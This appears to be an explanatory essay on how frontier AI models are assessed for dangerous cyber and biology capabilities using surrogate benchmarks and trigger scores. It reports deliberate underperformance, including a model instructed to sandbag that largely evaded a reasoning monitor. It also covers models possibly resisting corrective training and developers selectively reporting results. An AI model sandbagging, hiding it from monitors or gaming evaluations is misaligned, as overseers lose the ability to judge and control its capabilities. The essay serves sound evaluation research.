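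Even a private test can soon stop being useful. SRE-Bench, in which agents analyse compiled programs without the source code, uses 19 privately developed programs to avoid contamination. Astra solved 99.2% of the benchmark's 262 challenges with four attempts at each.

### Training aimed at the test

If a surrogate score is used only to trigger a direct test, training that raises the score without improving discovery leads only to an unnecessary test, but training that improves discovery more than it raises the score is more dangerous.

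In November 2026, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. Suppose such training raises a model's discovery ability by one standard deviation and its security-test score by half of one, but leaves its coding score unchanged. The predicted discovery score then rises by only 0.27. If the model is just below the trigger after this training, it has about a 42% chance of being above the danger line.

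One check is to predict each surrogate score from the others. A score far above its prediction suggests training aimed at that test, and a private test the developer has never seen can help confirm it. Comparing surrogate scores won't catch training that improves only the target capability, so any model with specialized security training should get a direct test of that capability, whatever its surrogate scores.

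Companies can also choose which results to report. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the best will beat the average by about 4.6 points. A company hoping to avoid a direct test could report the worst version instead. Evaluators should name the checkpoint before testing and ask for every result.

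### Refusals that look like inability

A model that refuses a task scores zero, the same as a model that can't do it. On a 60-question biology test, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90%.

The adjusted score is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which assumes that they were no harder than the others. Here that would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the threshold.

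Neither correction works as well for long agent tasks, because an agent may refuse halfway through or put in less effort. It is better to test the same model with its safeguards removed, as AISI did on Zero Energy. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests on one sensitive biology benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The raw score would have fallen to zero, and it would not have shown whether the model had lost any ability.

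But a version trained not to refuse can differ in other ways. On one protein test, OpenAI's version without refusals scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible when the purpose is to rule out a capability.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose while appearing to try. To test whether this could be detected, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, whereas the same monitor caught nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately failed.

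OpenAI told Astra to do this, so the experiment is evidence of ability rather than intent. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance, so evaluators shouldn't rely on reading a model's reasoning.

It also helps to compare a model's scores across tests. In the worked example, a model two standard deviations above average on coding should be about 1.33 above average on security. Only about 2% of such models would score 0.2 below average or worse on security without sandbagging. An evaluator who sees a score that low should look for the cause, which could be sandbagging, a refusal or a faulty harness.

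Results on individual tasks can also help, because a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind may be underperforming on purpose. This pattern also occurs without deliberate underperformance. On OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5.5 Instant failed a basic exercise in controlling a compromised machine but passed the expanded version.

Neither check would catch a model that underperformed evenly on everything. A stronger check is to briefly train a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. If the copy's score rises much more than a comparable model's after the same training, the original model probably had the ability already. This check could also fail if the model resisted the training, so a clearance should never rest on it alone.

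### How developers use surrogates

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster and less capable version of GPT-5.5, shows how the company used its older set of tests. From past incidents, OpenAI concluded that severe harm required three skills, and it chose a test for each:

| Skill | Test | Limitation that OpenAI acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Professional-level capture-the-flag tasks | Isolated skills and scripted attack paths |
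| Consistency | CVE-Bench | Web applications only |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber range | No active defenders, and less clutter than a real network |

OpenAI calls excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. The limitations support "not sufficient" well, but "necessary" is harder to defend. A model can qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities, so one that can't carry out a whole attack could fail the range and still qualify.

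OpenAI was more cautious than its rule required. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 9 of the range's 13 scenarios and GPT-5.5 Instant passed 10, yet OpenAI treated both as High. It treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High largely because its results were similar to GPT-5.4 Thinking's. Passing a scenario is also a low bar, since it requires only one success in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario 56% of the time.

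This comparison with an earlier model is common. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, calls it a relative capability assessment. OpenAI, for example, skipped its tests of whether GPT-5.5 Instant could speed up AI research because the model had done worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general tests. The argument is reasonable for closely related models, whose strengths are likely to be similar, but it would be much weaker for models from different companies.

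The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct alternative, the threat simulation assessment, in which people or models work through a large part of a realistic threat scenario. For vulnerability discovery, this would be an expert-supervised search of real software.

For Astra, OpenAI replaced the older set with four public benchmarks and two internal ones, and added expert-led tests. One of the internal benchmarks, Sandbox Bench, measures discovery and exploitation almost directly. It has 22 targets, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

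OpenAI published numerical thresholds for its biology tests but none for these six security benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell what score would have cleared Astra. The later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least separates the evaluations that inform the Critical cybersecurity decision from "additional informational assessments". Naming the decisive tests in advance makes it harder to choose them after seeing the scores.

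Anthropic has relied more on tests that resemble the target capability, such as its private test based on OSS-Fuzz and its attempts to exploit Firefox. These tests depend less on a fitted relation, but outsiders can't rerun the private one. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes an "alert threshold", which is very similar to a trigger score and is meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability.

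METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* makes the most explicit use of general benchmarks. It is a fill-in-the-blank template, hosted on METR's site, for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. It is marked "Example Draft" and names no author or date, but its reference scores include OpenAI's o1, so it dates from late 2024 or later. Neither METR nor any developer has adopted it as a policy. A later template on the same site, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

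Under the earlier template, a developer sets maximum scores on general tests, such as MMLU for knowledge and HumanEval for coding, and on cheap tests of dangerous skills. For cyberattacks, the suggested tests are Cybench and eyeballvul, a test of finding vulnerabilities in code. If a model reaches any of these maximum scores, the developer tests it more fully. The developer then repeats the fuller testing at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

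The template also distinguishes two scores. An "early warning threshold" is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. In the worked example, the early warning threshold corresponds to the trigger at +0.17, and the hazardous capability indicator to the danger line at +1.

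The template leaves the hardest part to the developer, who must fill in the blanks without a method for relating a Cybench score to real discoveries. The template's general tests are also far too easy for current frontier models, which would exceed any sensible maximum on MMLU or HumanEval. These tests could still help a small developer show that its model is too weak to need an expensive direct test.
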